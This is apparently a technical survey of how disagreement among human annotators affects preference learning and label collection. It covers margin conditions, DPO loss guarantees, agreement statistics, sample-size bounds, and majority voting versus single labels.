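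Their negative result assumes three things about the class: for any pair of replies, some model ranks the pair correctly; for any ε > 0, there is a pair whose scores differ by less than ε in every model; and one model scores everything 0. Suppose that all questions concern one such close pair and that everyone prefers the second reply. The zero model counts as choosing the first, so it is always wrong. Its logistic loss is ln 2, and no model in the class can go below ln(1 + e^(−ε)), which is at most ε/2 lower. With ε = 0.01, the zero model is within 0.005 of the lowest loss in the class but is wrong every time. Because ε can be arbitrarily small, any Γ that holds for all populations must be at least 1, which makes the bound vacuous.

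Mohri and Zhong conclude that minimizing the DPO loss gives no guarantee about ranking, but their proof shows only that near-minimizers can fail. The exact minimizer in their construction ranks the pair correctly. The zero model's excess loss over the best possible predictor is ln 2, so the unrestricted bounds of the previous section do not guarantee that it ranks well. The second assumption also rules out classes in which all scores can be multiplied by any factor, because the score difference on any pair that some model separates could then be made arbitrarily large. Elsewhere, Mohri and Zhong describe language models as having unbounded scores, and they prove that logistic training is consistent for such scalable classes if the set of pairs is finite, people are unanimous and some model ranks every pair correctly. The negative result therefore applies to networks with limited scores.

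Mohri and Zhong's remedy is to require a minimum score margin ρ. If every model in the class separates every pair by at least ρ, and some models separate it by exactly ρ in each direction, the excess 0-1 loss is at most 1/ρ times the excess logistic loss, when both minimizability gaps are zero. But a continuous model whose preference changes from one prompt to another must have a score difference of 0 somewhere in between, so ordinary neural networks cannot meet this requirement. Mohri and Zhong therefore put the margin in the loss. They replace Φ(s) with Φ(s − ρ), where Φ is the original loss and s is the score of the preferred reply minus that of the other. The factor in the bound becomes 1/Φ(−ρ), and the bound gains a term called the margin approximation gap.

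That term stays large when people disagree. If a share q of people prefer the less popular reply, the lowest shifted loss on the pair satisfies

(1 − q)·Φ(s − ρ) + q·Φ(−s − ρ) ≥ q·[ Φ(s − ρ) + Φ(−s − ρ) ] ≥ 2q·Φ(−ρ),

where the last step uses convexity. The extra term is this loss divided by Φ(−ρ), minus q, so it is at least q for every choice of ρ. On pairs that split 75–25 it is at least 0.25, half of the largest possible excess 0-1 loss. On pairs that split 60–40 it is at least 0.4, and the largest possible excess is only 0.2, so the bound says nothing. The shifted loss has a useful guarantee only where people nearly agree.

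The experiments test a version called SA-DPO, in which the required margin grows with the difference in meaning between the replies. Mohri and Zhong compare it with DPO and with SimPO, which uses one fixed margin. The table gives the percentage of test pairs ranked correctly, averaged over five runs. "Distinct" pairs differ in meaning by more than the median, and "similar" pairs by less.

| Data and model | Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
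|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3-8B | Distinct | 76.6 | 78.0 | 79.0 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3-8B | Similar | 71.6 | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3-8B | Most ambiguous 20% | 59.0 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| Argilla DPO-Mix-7k, Qwen2.5-7B | Distinct | 77.4 | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| Argilla DPO-Mix-7k, Qwen2.5-7B | Similar | 72.7 | 73.3 | 74.6 |

An automatic judge also preferred SA-DPO's replies to DPO's in 58.5% of comparisons. The gains are consistent, and large on the most ambiguous pairs, so the adaptive margin looks useful in practice. They are weaker evidence for the theory, because changing the loss can help for many reasons and DPO ranks most pairs correctly without a margin.

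Two smaller experiments are harder to interpret. On 100 pairs of nearly identical replies, SA-DPO reached a training loss of 0.003 and DPO 0.170. SA-DPO is meant to relax the separation of such pairs, but its score differences were about 6.3, against 1.7 for DPO. On a set of human comparisons with ρ = 1, accuracy was 71.6% for DPO and 99.7% for a cubic version of the hinge loss. A model can match 99.7% of single recorded choices on fresh data only if people almost never disagree, so this figure probably reflects how closely the model fitted its training data.

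### Are large models close to well specified?

One could object that all these failures depend on small model classes. Adding an intercept to the three-type example gives the model three parameters for three types of question. It can then match every answer probability, so both squared and logistic training find the correct rule. Large neural networks are far more flexible. In a well-specified class, G is zero and the unrestricted bounds apply.

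For preferences, size alone does not make a class well specified. A model that gives each reply one score also needs people's choices to follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring one reply to another equal the difference between their scores. Mohri and Zhong prove that G is zero for logistic loss if this holds and the class contains the true scores. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two ways the Bradley-Terry assumption fails: preferences can form a cycle, and annotators can value different things. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four replies of two kinds. One reply beats a second 98% of the time, the second beats a third 94% of the time, and the third beats the first 64% of the time. The average log-odds between the two kinds favour one kind, but the best-fitting scores favour the other on average. A larger model would not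 change this as long as it gives each reply a single score.

None of these works measures how close large models come to the true answer probabilities, but several kinds of evidence would help show this. Zhong says "we cannot hope to estimate" the minimizability gap G, but repeated answers can at least bound it from above. If the class can match η on each question separately, a model's excess squared loss S is its excess within the class plus G, so S is at least G. The previous section gave an unbiased estimate of S. If S stops falling as answers are added but falls again when the model grows, the smaller class was probably too restricted.

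Another test needs only one fresh answer per question. If a model outputs the true probabilities, the difference between the recorded answer and its prediction averages zero in every group of questions. In the three-type example, the least-squares model gives answer 1 a probability of 0.34 on the third type, but 60% of people choose it, so the average difference there is 0.26. Researchers can look for such groups by training a second model to predict the differences. If it can predict them on new data, the first model is missing something. A failure to predict them is weaker evidence that the first model is right, since the second model may share its limitations. Calibration over all questions together is not enough, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

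## Checking the gap on real human answers

The earlier sections took the gap h as given. Measuring it requires several answers to the same question, because one answer cannot show how people split. The check starts with questions drawn at random from those the model will face, including disputed ones. For each question, k randomly chosen people answer without seeing each other's answers, with k fixed in advance. Most datasets with repeated answers report only how often two people agree, which is not enough to establish a margin condition.

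### What agreement measures

Two independently chosen people both give answer 1 with probability η² and both give answer 0 with probability (1 − η)². Substituting η = (1 + m)/2 turns the sum into (1 + m²)/2, and averaging over questions gives

agreement rate = (1 + E[m²])/2.

An agreement rate of a therefore implies a mean squared gap of 2a − 1. The smallest squared gap cannot exceed this mean, so the agreement rate gives only an upper bound on the smallest gap, h ≤ √(2a − 1).

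Take 73%, a typical figure from early work on training language models with human feedback. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports it for researchers comparing summaries, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports 72.6% for the people who labelled its training data. The mean squared gap is then 0.46, which two very different populations can produce:

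- Every question has a gap of √0.46 ≈ 0.68, so 84% of people give the majority answer. The margin condition holds with h = 0.68.
- People are unanimous on 46% of questions and split evenly on the other 54%. The margin condition fails for every positive h.

The lowest achievable error rate is 16% in the first population and 27% in the second. In *When Annotators Disagree*, Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues convert agreement into a noise rate by assuming that annotators err independently, with probabilities that depend only on the true answer, not on the question. With two equally common answers, their method gives 16% for both populations, which is too low for the second.

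Breaking agreement down by type of question improves the check and takes little extra work. In the summarization study, researchers agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons and about 65% on the hardest. The 65% figure lowers the upper bound on h to 0.55, which rules out a common gap of 0.68.

### Agreement in recent datasets

Several papers from 2026 report agreement on medical, safety and preference questions:

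- For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of a medical benchmark, two physicians judged whether answers met 911 rubric items.
- For *MedPRMBench* (2026), pairs of physicians marked errors in 5,763 steps of medical reasoning.
- *PrivacyAlign* (2026) asked crowdworkers whether AI agents' responses leaked sensitive information or omitted relevant information. It has 3,516 annotations of 1,350 response pairs.
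- For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), eight physicians labelled whether choices in 50 clinical cases promote a value, violate it or are neutral.
- *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people to compare how persuasive arguments were.
- Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed MultiPref, a 2024 set of 10,461 pairs of chatbot replies. Two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair and could call it a tie.

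With K possible answers, the ceiling on h becomes √((Ka − 1)/(K − 1)), which is the earlier formula when K = 2.

| Source | Judgment | Possible labels | Agreement | Ceiling on h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MedPRMBench* | Error in a reasoning step | 2 | 84.7% | 0.83 |
| *PrivacyAlign* | Leak | 2 | 78.4% | 0.75 |
| *PrivacyAlign* | Omission | 2 | 75.8% | 0.72 |
| *JHealthBench-L* | Rubric item met | 2 | 75.6% | 0.72 |
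| *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* | Effect of a choice on a value | 3 | 59.0% | 0.62 |
| Jha, experts only | Better reply, or a tie | 3 | 49.9% | 0.50 |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | More persuasive argument | 2 | 56.0% | 0.35 |

None of these ceilings is evidence of a gap. Even with 84.7% agreement, up to 31% of the questions could be coin flips.

The average size of the majority is an unreliable measure of the gap because a small panel usually has a majority by chance. The average is 65.2% in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, which suggests a gap of 0.30, but five people who all flip coins would have an average majority of 69%.

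Many datasets report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for how often people would agree by chance. If p is the overall share of answer 1, kappa equals Var(η)/(p(1 − p)), so it measures how much η varies between questions, not how far η is from 1/2. For the omission labels in *PrivacyAlign*, kappa is 0.12 because annotators reported omissions in 16.5% of responses. If every response had the same 16.5% chance of this label, kappa would be zero, but every gap would be 0.67. Kappa equals the mean squared gap only if both answers are equally common overall.

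### What more answers per question add

Code each answer as 1 or −1. One answer to question x then averages m(x), and the product of j independent answers averages m(x)^j. Pairs give E[m²], which is the agreement formula again. Triples give E[m³], whose sign depends on which answer has the code 1. If that choice is arbitrary, as when two replies appear in random order, E[m³] is zero and the third answer reveals nothing new about the distribution of gaps. Four answers give E[m⁴], which separates the two populations with 73% agreement:

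| Split among four people | Gap of 0.68 everywhere | 46% unanimous, 54% coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 50% | 53% |
| 3–1 | 39% | 27% |
| 2–2 | 11% | 20% |

Four answers also limit the share of close questions. Let μ = E[m²] and V = E[m⁴] − μ². Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, gives

P( |m| ≤ t ) ≤ V / (V + (μ − t²)²) whenever t² < μ.

Suppose agreement is 73% and 37.5% of questions split 3–1. The share of 3–1 splits is (1 − E[m⁴])/2, so E[m⁴] is 0.25. Combined with the agreement rate, this means that at most 18% of questions have a gap of 0.2 or less. With the agreement rate alone, the upper bound would be 56%.

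Deciding whether a single question has a gap of h or no gap takes many more answers. The average of k coded answers has a standard deviation of up to 1/√k, so k must be well above 1/h². For a 5% chance of each kind of mistake, k is about 13/h² when h is small. The decision takes about 1,300 answers for h = 0.1, 320 for h = 0.2 and 46 for h = 0.5.

### Estimating the distribution of gaps

Plotting each question's vote share distorts the distribution of gaps. If every question has a gap of 0.68 and ten people answer each, about 6% of questions split 6–4 or closer. If every question is a coin flip, 11% split 8–2 or more unevenly.

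Estimating the whole distribution of η at once is better. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, first estimate the average of η^j for each j up to k, using the share of all groups of j answers to the same question in which every answer is 1. They then use a linear program to find the share of questions at each point on a fine grid from 0 to 1 that best matches these averages. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, instead choose the shares that make the observed vote counts most likely.

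The error is the average distance that η would have to move to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. With enough questions, it is of order 1/k for both methods, compared with 1/√k for raw vote shares. Tian and colleagues prove that k answers per question determine only the first k averages, so no method can guarantee an error below 1/(4k), however many questions there are. On the scale of m, this bound is 1/(2k), or 0.05 for ten answers.

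Several distributions can fit the same vote counts, and one may have many more close questions than another. One can therefore search all distributions that fit the counts within sampling error for the smallest and largest share of questions with |m| ≤ t. If the largest share is too high, the next step is to collect more answers to the questions that look closest. The closeness of these questions must be judged from the new answers alone, because questions selected for a near-even split tend to look closer than they are.

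Another way to check the gap is to estimate the lowest achievable error rate from vote shares. These estimates are too low on average. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* proves that, with k answers per question, this bias shrinks like 1/k if there is a fixed gap, but only like 1/√k in the worst case. With ten answers, the estimate averages 0.245 on a 75–25 question, where the true value is 0.25, and 0.377 on an even split, where the true value is 0.5. An estimate that keeps rising well beyond ten answers per question is a sign of many close questions.

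A sample can refute a margin condition but never prove that it holds on every question. If none of 300 sampled questions is close, up to 1% of the population could still be close, at 95% confidence.

Testing for a gap with only one answer per question requires strong assumptions about how η varies. In *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms*, Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2025) assume normally distributed features and a linear rule for the majority answers. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time and accepts with high probability if these assumptions hold and there is a fixed gap. Acceptance certifies that the learned rule is nearly as accurate as the best linear rule, but not that the gap exists. They also show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no such test runs in polynomial time if the gap may be zero.

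### Choosing between a fixed and a graded condition

Let F(t) be the estimated share of questions with |m| ≤ t. If F is zero up to some t, a fixed gap of h = t is reasonable. If F rises gradually from zero, the graded condition from the section on 0-1 loss fits better, and its exponent a is the slope of ln F against ln t. For example, F(0.1) = 2% and F(0.2) = 8% give a = 2. This slope is an extrapolation, because the condition concerns arbitrarily small gaps, which a few answers per question cannot resolve. If a positive share of questions are exact ties, as in the second 73% population, the graded condition fails too.

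A practical compromise is a fixed gap with exceptions. Suppose all but a share ε of questions have a gap of at least h. A model can depart from the majority on at most a share ε of questions in the exceptional group, so for 0-1 loss

E[Z²] ≤ E[Z]/h + ε.

The extra term matters little until the excess loss falls to about hε, which is 0.005 for h = 0.5 and ε = 1%. Above that level, learning is about as fast as it would be if every question had a gap.

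### When answers are not independent

If two people's answers to the same question have correlation ρ, the agreement rate rises to

(1 + E[m²] + ρ(1 − E[m²]))/2.

With ρ = 0.2, a mean squared gap of 0.325 is enough for 73% agreement, and the ceiling on h falls from 0.68 to 0.57. The effect can be much larger. In the summarization study, researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other.

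Shared information can have the same effect without discussion. The physicians in *MedPRMBench* worked separately, but both saw the same machine-generated error labels, which counted as their own unless they changed them. *PrivacyAlign* had annotators commit to a judgment first, then showed them an AI-written comparison of the responses and let them revise. This may correct oversights, but it also exposes all the annotators to the same text.

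*PrivacyAlign* also added annotators when the existing ones disagreed without a clear majority, which can bias agreement upwards. Suppose two people answer a question with two equally likely answers, and a third joins only if they disagree. Half the time the first two agree. Otherwise the final split is 2–1, and one of the three pairs agrees. The average pairwise agreement is then 67% instead of 50%. Using only the first two answers avoids this bias.

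People can differ in skill and still give independent answers. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of δ-margin Majority Voting for Quality Assurance*, show that if each answer comes from a freshly drawn person who has not seen the others, only the average accuracy on that question matters. This assumption is less realistic when the pool of people is small. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), MultiPref's annotations come from 227 people, or about 184 judgments each. Error bars should therefore account for the sampling of people as well as questions. *JHealthBench-L* has 911 items but only two physicians, so it provides little evidence of how well other physicians would agree.

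Measuring agreement cannot reveal an error that most people share, even if their answers are fully independent. Agreement depends on m², so it is the same whether 90% of people are right or 90% are wrong. The section "When most people give the wrong answer" covers this problem.

### Error, ambiguity or different values

The reason for a disagreement does not affect the bounds, since η counts all answers alike, but it determines whether better instructions or clearer questions could widen the gap. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found opposing preferences on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, another set of chatbot replies. They looked for the causes in samples of these pairs, allowing more than one cause per pair:

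| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotator error. The evidence is suggestive, but a visible difference in length does not prove that anyone chose based on length.

Asking the same person twice separates inconsistency from stable differences between people. Let mᵢ(x) be the signed gap in person i's own answers over many repeated answers to x. The average of mᵢ² over people is m² plus the variance of mᵢ between people, so the average repeat agreement for one person exceeds agreement between two people by half that variance. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply in 68.0% of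 them. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one reply "much better" and 58.6% where they had first called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but it suggests that inconsistency alone can produce a lot of disagreement.

Repeating a question does not detect every problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes genuine preferences from absent opinions, opinions formed on the spot and measurement flaws. It recommends repeating questions, rewording them and randomizing the order of options. But someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass a repeat test while answering a different question from someone who reads it as "supportive".

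Evidence for differences in values is mixed. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), the same 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts. Personal traits explained 2% of the variance in ratings, or 7% with interactions between traits, while features of the prompts explained 27%. The remaining variance could come from inconsistency or from values the study did not measure.

Jha compared experts with crowdworkers on the 2,885 MultiPref pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The groups chose opposite replies in 9.2% of these pairs. The rate would be between 7% and 11% even if all four people came from one population with 73% agreement and no ties, so it does not by itself show that the groups differ. Three AI judges agreed with the crowdworkers' majority 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts', which is better evidence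 of a difference.

### Discarding and rewording close questions

Discarding close questions can make a margin condition true, but only for the questions that remain, and it may still fail for those if the filter uses only a few votes. Suppose a dataset keeps only questions on which two people agree. In the second 73% population, 37% of the remaining questions are still coin flips, and two new people would agree on 81.5% of all the remaining questions. Reusing the original two answers to measure agreement would give 100%, because the filter kept only questions on which they agree.

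Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected three to five judgments per pair of replies, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped pairs where even those three differed widely. The remaining 40,476 pairs have a weighted kappa of 0.89, which they attribute partly to this filtering. If five people chose between two answers by flipping coins, at least three would always agree, so keeping the three that agreed most would produce perfect agreement from pure noise. The kappa therefore describes agreement among the retained judgments and doesn't show how people in general would split.

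Removing people rather than questions changes η itself. When Ghafouri and colleagues excluded highly inconsistent annotators, the majority's harm classification flipped for 18.6% of prompts and average ratings moved by more than 13 points out of 100. The inconsistent annotators' ratings therefore differed from everyone else's by more than random noise.

Close questions can also be useful for training. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, note that the Llama team collected preferences at four strengths but trained Llama 3 only on the two strongest. In their experiments, reward models improved when the training data included some tied pairs. They also suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the reply. A single answer would then give information about η, if people's guesses about others are right on average.

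Datasets built to study disagreement have the opposite bias. Li and colleagues aimed for 84% of their prompts to come from the middle of the harm scale. Zhang, Milli and colleagues released 233,319 comparisons with *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). These include 2,582 sets of replies with at least ten annotators each, enough to study the distribution of gaps. But they generated the replies to represent diverse values, so close questions may be more common than in ordinary use.

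Rewording an ambiguous question can widen its gap, but the new gap does not apply to users who keep asking the original. Changing how people see a question can narrow the gap. CIFAR-10H has about 50 labels for each of 10,000 small images. Its annotators saw the shrunken images, whereas the original labels came largely from searches for full-size images. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* gives this difference as the reason the error rate estimated from the new labels is higher than an existing classifier's error rate on the original labels.

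## How many human answers are needed

The number of answers a learner needs to find the majority answers grows roughly as 1/h², where h is the gap. Questions that split 55–45 therefore need about 80 times as many answers as questions that split 95–5.

### A finite set of rules

Suppose a learner has N candidate rules, one of which, f*, gives the majority answer to every question. The learner collects n answers, each to a randomly drawn question, and picks the rule that matches the most answers. Let f be another candidate that is wrong on a share w of questions, and let Z be its excess 0-1 loss over f* on one recorded answer. The learner can pick f only if the n values of Z add up to zero or less.

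For any θ > 0, Markov's inequality bounds the chance of this by (E[e^(−θZ)])^n. If the gap is h wherever the rules differ,

E[e^(−θZ)] = 1 − w + w·[ ((1 + h)/2)·e^(−θ) + ((1 − h)/2)·e^θ ].

The bracket is the expression from the central condition. It is smallest when θ is half the log-odds, where it equals √(1 − h²). Larger gaps only make it smaller at that θ. Writing c = 1 − √(1 − h²), the rival's chance is therefore at most

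(1 − c·w)^n ≤ e^(−c·w·n).

There are fewer than N rivals, so the chance that any rule with a share w or more of wrong answers wins is at most N·e^(−cwn). This is below δ once n ≥ ln(N/δ)/(c·w). Since c is at least h²/2, the chosen rule satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

share of wrong answers ≤ 2·ln(N/δ)/(h²n) and excess 0-1 loss ≤ 2·ln(N/δ)/(hn).

The second bound follows from the same argument with w ≤ r/h, where r is the excess loss. Yan uses Bernstein's inequality instead and gets a bound of 4·ln(N/δ)/(hn), which is twice as large.

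The table uses the exact c, with N = 10⁶ rules and δ = 0.01. Twenty yes-or-no design choices produce about that many rules.

| Split of answers | Gap h | Answers for 1% wrong | Same, with Yan's constant | Answers for an excess loss of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95–5 | 0.9 | 3,270 | 9,100 | 2,940 |
| 75–25 | 0.5 | 13,750 | 29,500 | 6,870 |
| 55–45 | 0.1 | 367,500 | 737,000 | 36,700 |
| No guaranteed gap | 0 | no guarantee | no guarantee | 368,000 |

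The third and fifth columns differ greatly for close questions because a wrong answer to one adds only h to the 0-1 loss. The smaller number of human answers is therefore enough for matching individual people, but not for finding the majority answer.

The number of rules N matters much less than the gap h. Raising N from a million to a trillion increases the number of answers needed by 75%, whereas halving h roughly quadruples it. But for large neural networks, the number of possible rules is a poor guide to how many answers training needs. A billion 16-bit weights allow 2^(16 billion) settings, for which the formula gives about 8 trillion answers at h = 0.5, yet people fine-tune such networks on far fewer.

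### Classes of finite VC dimension

There are infinitely many rules with continuous weights, so the VC dimension V replaces ln N. V is the largest number of questions on which the class can produce every pattern of answers. Linear rules with d features and an intercept have V = d + 1.

If the class contains the majority rule, the upper bound of Massart and Nédélec on the expected excess 0-1 loss is

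κ·(V/(nh))·(1 + ln(nh²/V)) for h > √(V/n), and κ·√(V/n) for smaller h.

If the class does not contain the majority rule, the bound increases by twice the excess loss of the best rule in the class. Because κ has no stated value, the result shows how the number of human answers needed scales but not how large it is.

Their lower bound does have an explicit constant. For V ≥ 2 and n ≥ V, no learner can guarantee an expected excess loss below

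(V − 1)/(54nh) for h ≥ √((V − 1)/n), and √((V − 1)/n)/54 for smaller h.

The proof uses V questions on which the class can produce every pattern of answers. Of these, V − 1 are rare, each with probability 2/(9nh²), and the majority answer to each rare question can be either 0 or 1. The learner then receives about 2/(9h²) answers to each rare question, which is 22 for h = 0.1 and about one for h = 0.5. That is too few to identify the majority answer reliably, and answers to the other questions don't help.

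In this construction, the expected share of wrong answers is at least (V − 1)/(54nh²). With 100 features and an intercept, reducing it to 1% takes at least 230 human answers for h = 0.9, 740 for h = 0.5 and 18,500 for h = 0.1. These minimums are for the worst population, and the true requirement may be much higher.

Both bounds change form at about h = √(V/n), so a gap of h starts to help once there are about V/h² answers. For V = 101, that is about 400 answers at h = 0.5 and 10,100 at h = 0.1.

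The logarithm in the upper bound is necessary for some classes but not others. Massart and Nédélec show that it can be dropped if there are only V questions and the class contains every pattern of answers to them. For linear rules with at least two features, it is necessary, apart from a factor of 1 − h that they could not remove. Linear rules can pick out any small group from an arbitrarily large set of suitably placed questions, so the learner must also find out which questions are in the group.

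### Random flips

People misclick, stop paying attention, or sometimes answer at random to protect their privacy. Suppose each answer is flipped with probability ρ, independently of the question and the answer. The probability of answer 1 becomes (1 − ρ)η + ρ(1 − η), so the signed gap becomes (1 − 2ρ)·m. The majority answer stays the same if ρ is below 1/2, but the gap shrinks from h to (1 − 2ρ)h. By the 1/h² rule, the budget grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)². The last two columns give the exact budgets when 1% of answers are flipped, with N and δ as before.

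| Flip rate ρ | Factor 1/(1 − 2ρ)² | Answers, unanimous questions | Answers, 75–25 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,840 | 13,750 |
| 5% | 1.23 | 3,270 | 17,200 |
| 10% | 1.56 | 4,610 | 22,100 |
| 20% | 2.78 | 9,210 | 40,000 |
| 30% | 6.25 | 22,100 | 91,200 |

Flips increase the number of answers needed by a larger factor when people agree more. At a flip rate of 10%, unanimous questions need 2.5 times as many answers, because a single contrary answer no longer rules out a candidate. Questions with a 75–25 split need 1.6 times as many, close to the increase expected from the 1/h² rule.

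Lopsided errors are more dangerous than symmetric ones because they can change which answer has the majority. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes an annotator by two numbers, the chance a of recording 1 when the true label is 0 and the chance b of recording 1 when it is 1. If the true probability of a 1 is η, the recorded probability is a + (b − a)η. With symmetric flips, b − a = 1 − 2ρ. For example, if a faulty form turns 40% of 1s into 0s but never turns 0s into 1s, a question on which 75% of people choose 1 will have only 45% of its answers recorded as 1, and the recorded majority will be wrong. The paper finds that neither more data nor a majority vote generally removes the resulting bias in measures of calibration. In the example, too, extra answers would only make the learner more confident in the wrong majority.

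### Repeat or spread

A common way to handle noise is to ask several people the same question and keep the majority answer. If k people answer independently, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that their majority is wrong or tied by

exp(−kh²/2).

For k = 25 and h = 0.5 this gives 4.4%, compared with the actual 0.3% mentioned earlier. By either figure, asking the same question repeatedly soon makes its label reliable, but each repeated answer could have been collected for a new question instead.

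With three voters who are each right 75% of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.75³ + 3·0.75²·0.25 = 84.4%. The gap rises from 0.5 to 0.69, a factor of 1.375. By the 1/h² rule, the learner needs 1/1.375² = 53% as many questions, but each question takes three answers, so the total number of answers is about 1.6 times as large.

| One voter right | Three-vote majority right | Gap, one vote → three | Cost of voting, 1/h² rule | Cost of voting, exact c |
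|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57.5% | 0.10 → 0.15 | 1.34 times | 1.34 times |
| 75% | 84.4% | 0.50 → 0.69 | 1.59 times | 1.47 times |
| 95% | 99.3% | 0.90 → 0.99 | 2.50 times | 2.04 times |

In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) study this choice for test sets that compare two classifiers. If q is the share of voters who are right, using three votes per question multiplies the measured gap between the classifiers by 1 + 2q(1 − q). This factor is at most 1.5, but it would have to exceed √3 ≈ 1.73 to justify the extra answers. They prove that one label per question is best for any sufficiently large budget, and a numerical search over nearly five billion settings found no exception for small budgets. Their theorem can fail if label errors systematically favour the worse classifier, if voting helps mainly on questions that favour the better one, or if new questions are expensive.

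Much of the waste comes from discarding the vote counts. At h = 0.5, the bound for a finite set of rules requires 47% more answers with majority votes than with one answer per question, but only 15% more if the learner keeps all three answers as separate data points. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) finds that for logistic regression in large samples, with normally distributed features and a well-specified model, n questions with m separate answers each determine the rule's direction as precisely as nm questions with one answer each. When the model trains on majority votes instead, the variance falls only as 1/√m, and the scores are too large by a factor of about √m.

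Training experiments mostly favour spreading answers over more examples when the noise is moderate. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) finds that labelling many examples once is better than labelling a few repeatedly, as long as worker quality is above a threshold. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) compares 12,000 examples labelled once with 4,000 labelled three times. Dorner and Hardt cite it as evidence for single labels when fine-tuning language models with realistic noise. They also cite an earlier study of decision trees in which repeated labelling worked better when labels were very noisy.

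Spreading the answers over more people also helps. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proves an error bound for reward models that adapt to individuals. With a fixed number of raters, part of the bound stays no matter how many examples each rater labels. For a given total number of examples, the bound is lowest when each rater labels only one.

### When repetition is right

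Collecting several answers to each question can save money when questions are expensive, as with medical scans. At h = 0.5, three answers per question are cheaper than one if finding a new question costs more than about 0.9 times as much as an answer. If the learner keeps the answers separate, the threshold is about a quarter of the cost of an answer.

Majority votes can also help when the model is misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent the true probabilities. Cheng and colleagues show that increasing the number of answers per question, m, may then not reduce the variance at all if the learner keeps the answers separate, whereas with majority votes the variance still falls like 1/√m. Majority votes also help in the three-type example from "Why the lowest-loss model can still choose wrongly", where least squares failed because agreement was uneven. With about 45 votes per question,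 the 60–40 types look almost as one-sided as the 95–5 type, and least squares gets all three right.

If the goal is to learn how people split, repeated answers to the same item are the data needed. This applies to measuring the gap, covered in the previous section, and to comparing a model's outputs with the whole distribution of responses. For such comparisons, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that collecting more responses per item is an efficient way to reach statistical significance, and that ignoring differences between raters makes results look more significant than they are.

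Anyone who does use majority votes can collect fewer answers by stopping early. If the first two of three voters agree, the third cannot change the result. At 75% accuracy this happens 62.5% of the time, so the average falls from 3 answers to 2.4 and the overhead from 47% to 16%. *Minority Reports* (2025) applies a more elaborate stopping policy to two image datasets with about 212,000 tasks in total. The policy cuts annotation costs by 35% and preserves more than 99.9% of the majority-vote labels. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) works out how much annotator noise there can be before majority voting stops being the best possible way to combine votes.

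The 1/h² rule also helps in choosing between experts and cheaper annotators. If both groups have the same majority answers, an answer that costs a tenth as much is the better buy when its gap is more than 1/√10, or about a third, of the expert's gap. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) tests such a choice by fine-tuning models on five two-answer tasks, with good labels at $1 and weak ones at $0.10. Weak labels alone were best for budgets up to $64, a mixture was best between $256 and $1,024, and good labels alone were best above that. The 1/h² rule cannot explain this change, since it predicts the same choice at every budget. The change probably occurs because the weak labels contain systematic errors, which do not average out as more labels are added.

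### Choosing which questions to ask

A learner can sometimes need far fewer answers if it chooses its questions instead of drawing them at random. Suppose questions lie on a line, the majority answer changes at one of 100 possible cutoffs, and h = 0.5 everywhere. The learner can ask 25 people about the middle question, discard the half of the cutoffs that their majority rules out, and repeat. Seven steps take 175 answers and find the right cutoff with about 98% probability. With random questions, the finite-class formula requires about 6,200 answers for the same reliability.

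Often the learner cannot make up its own questions and instead receives them one at a time. In selective sampling, it predicts the answer to each question and then decides whether to ask a person. It asks only when its estimate is so close to the boundary that the majority answer is still in doubt.

Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan (2012), in *Selective Sampling and Active Learning from Single and Multiple Teachers*, analyse a version in which the signed gap m(x) is a linear function of d features. The learner estimates m(x) by regularized least squares and calculates an uncertainty radius around the estimate. If zero lies within the radius, the learner asks for a human answer; otherwise it keeps its prediction and discards the question. The radius is small for questions with features similar to those already asked about and large for unfamiliar ones. With high probability, m(x) lies within the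 radius on every round, so the learner predicts the majority answer to every question it does not ask about.

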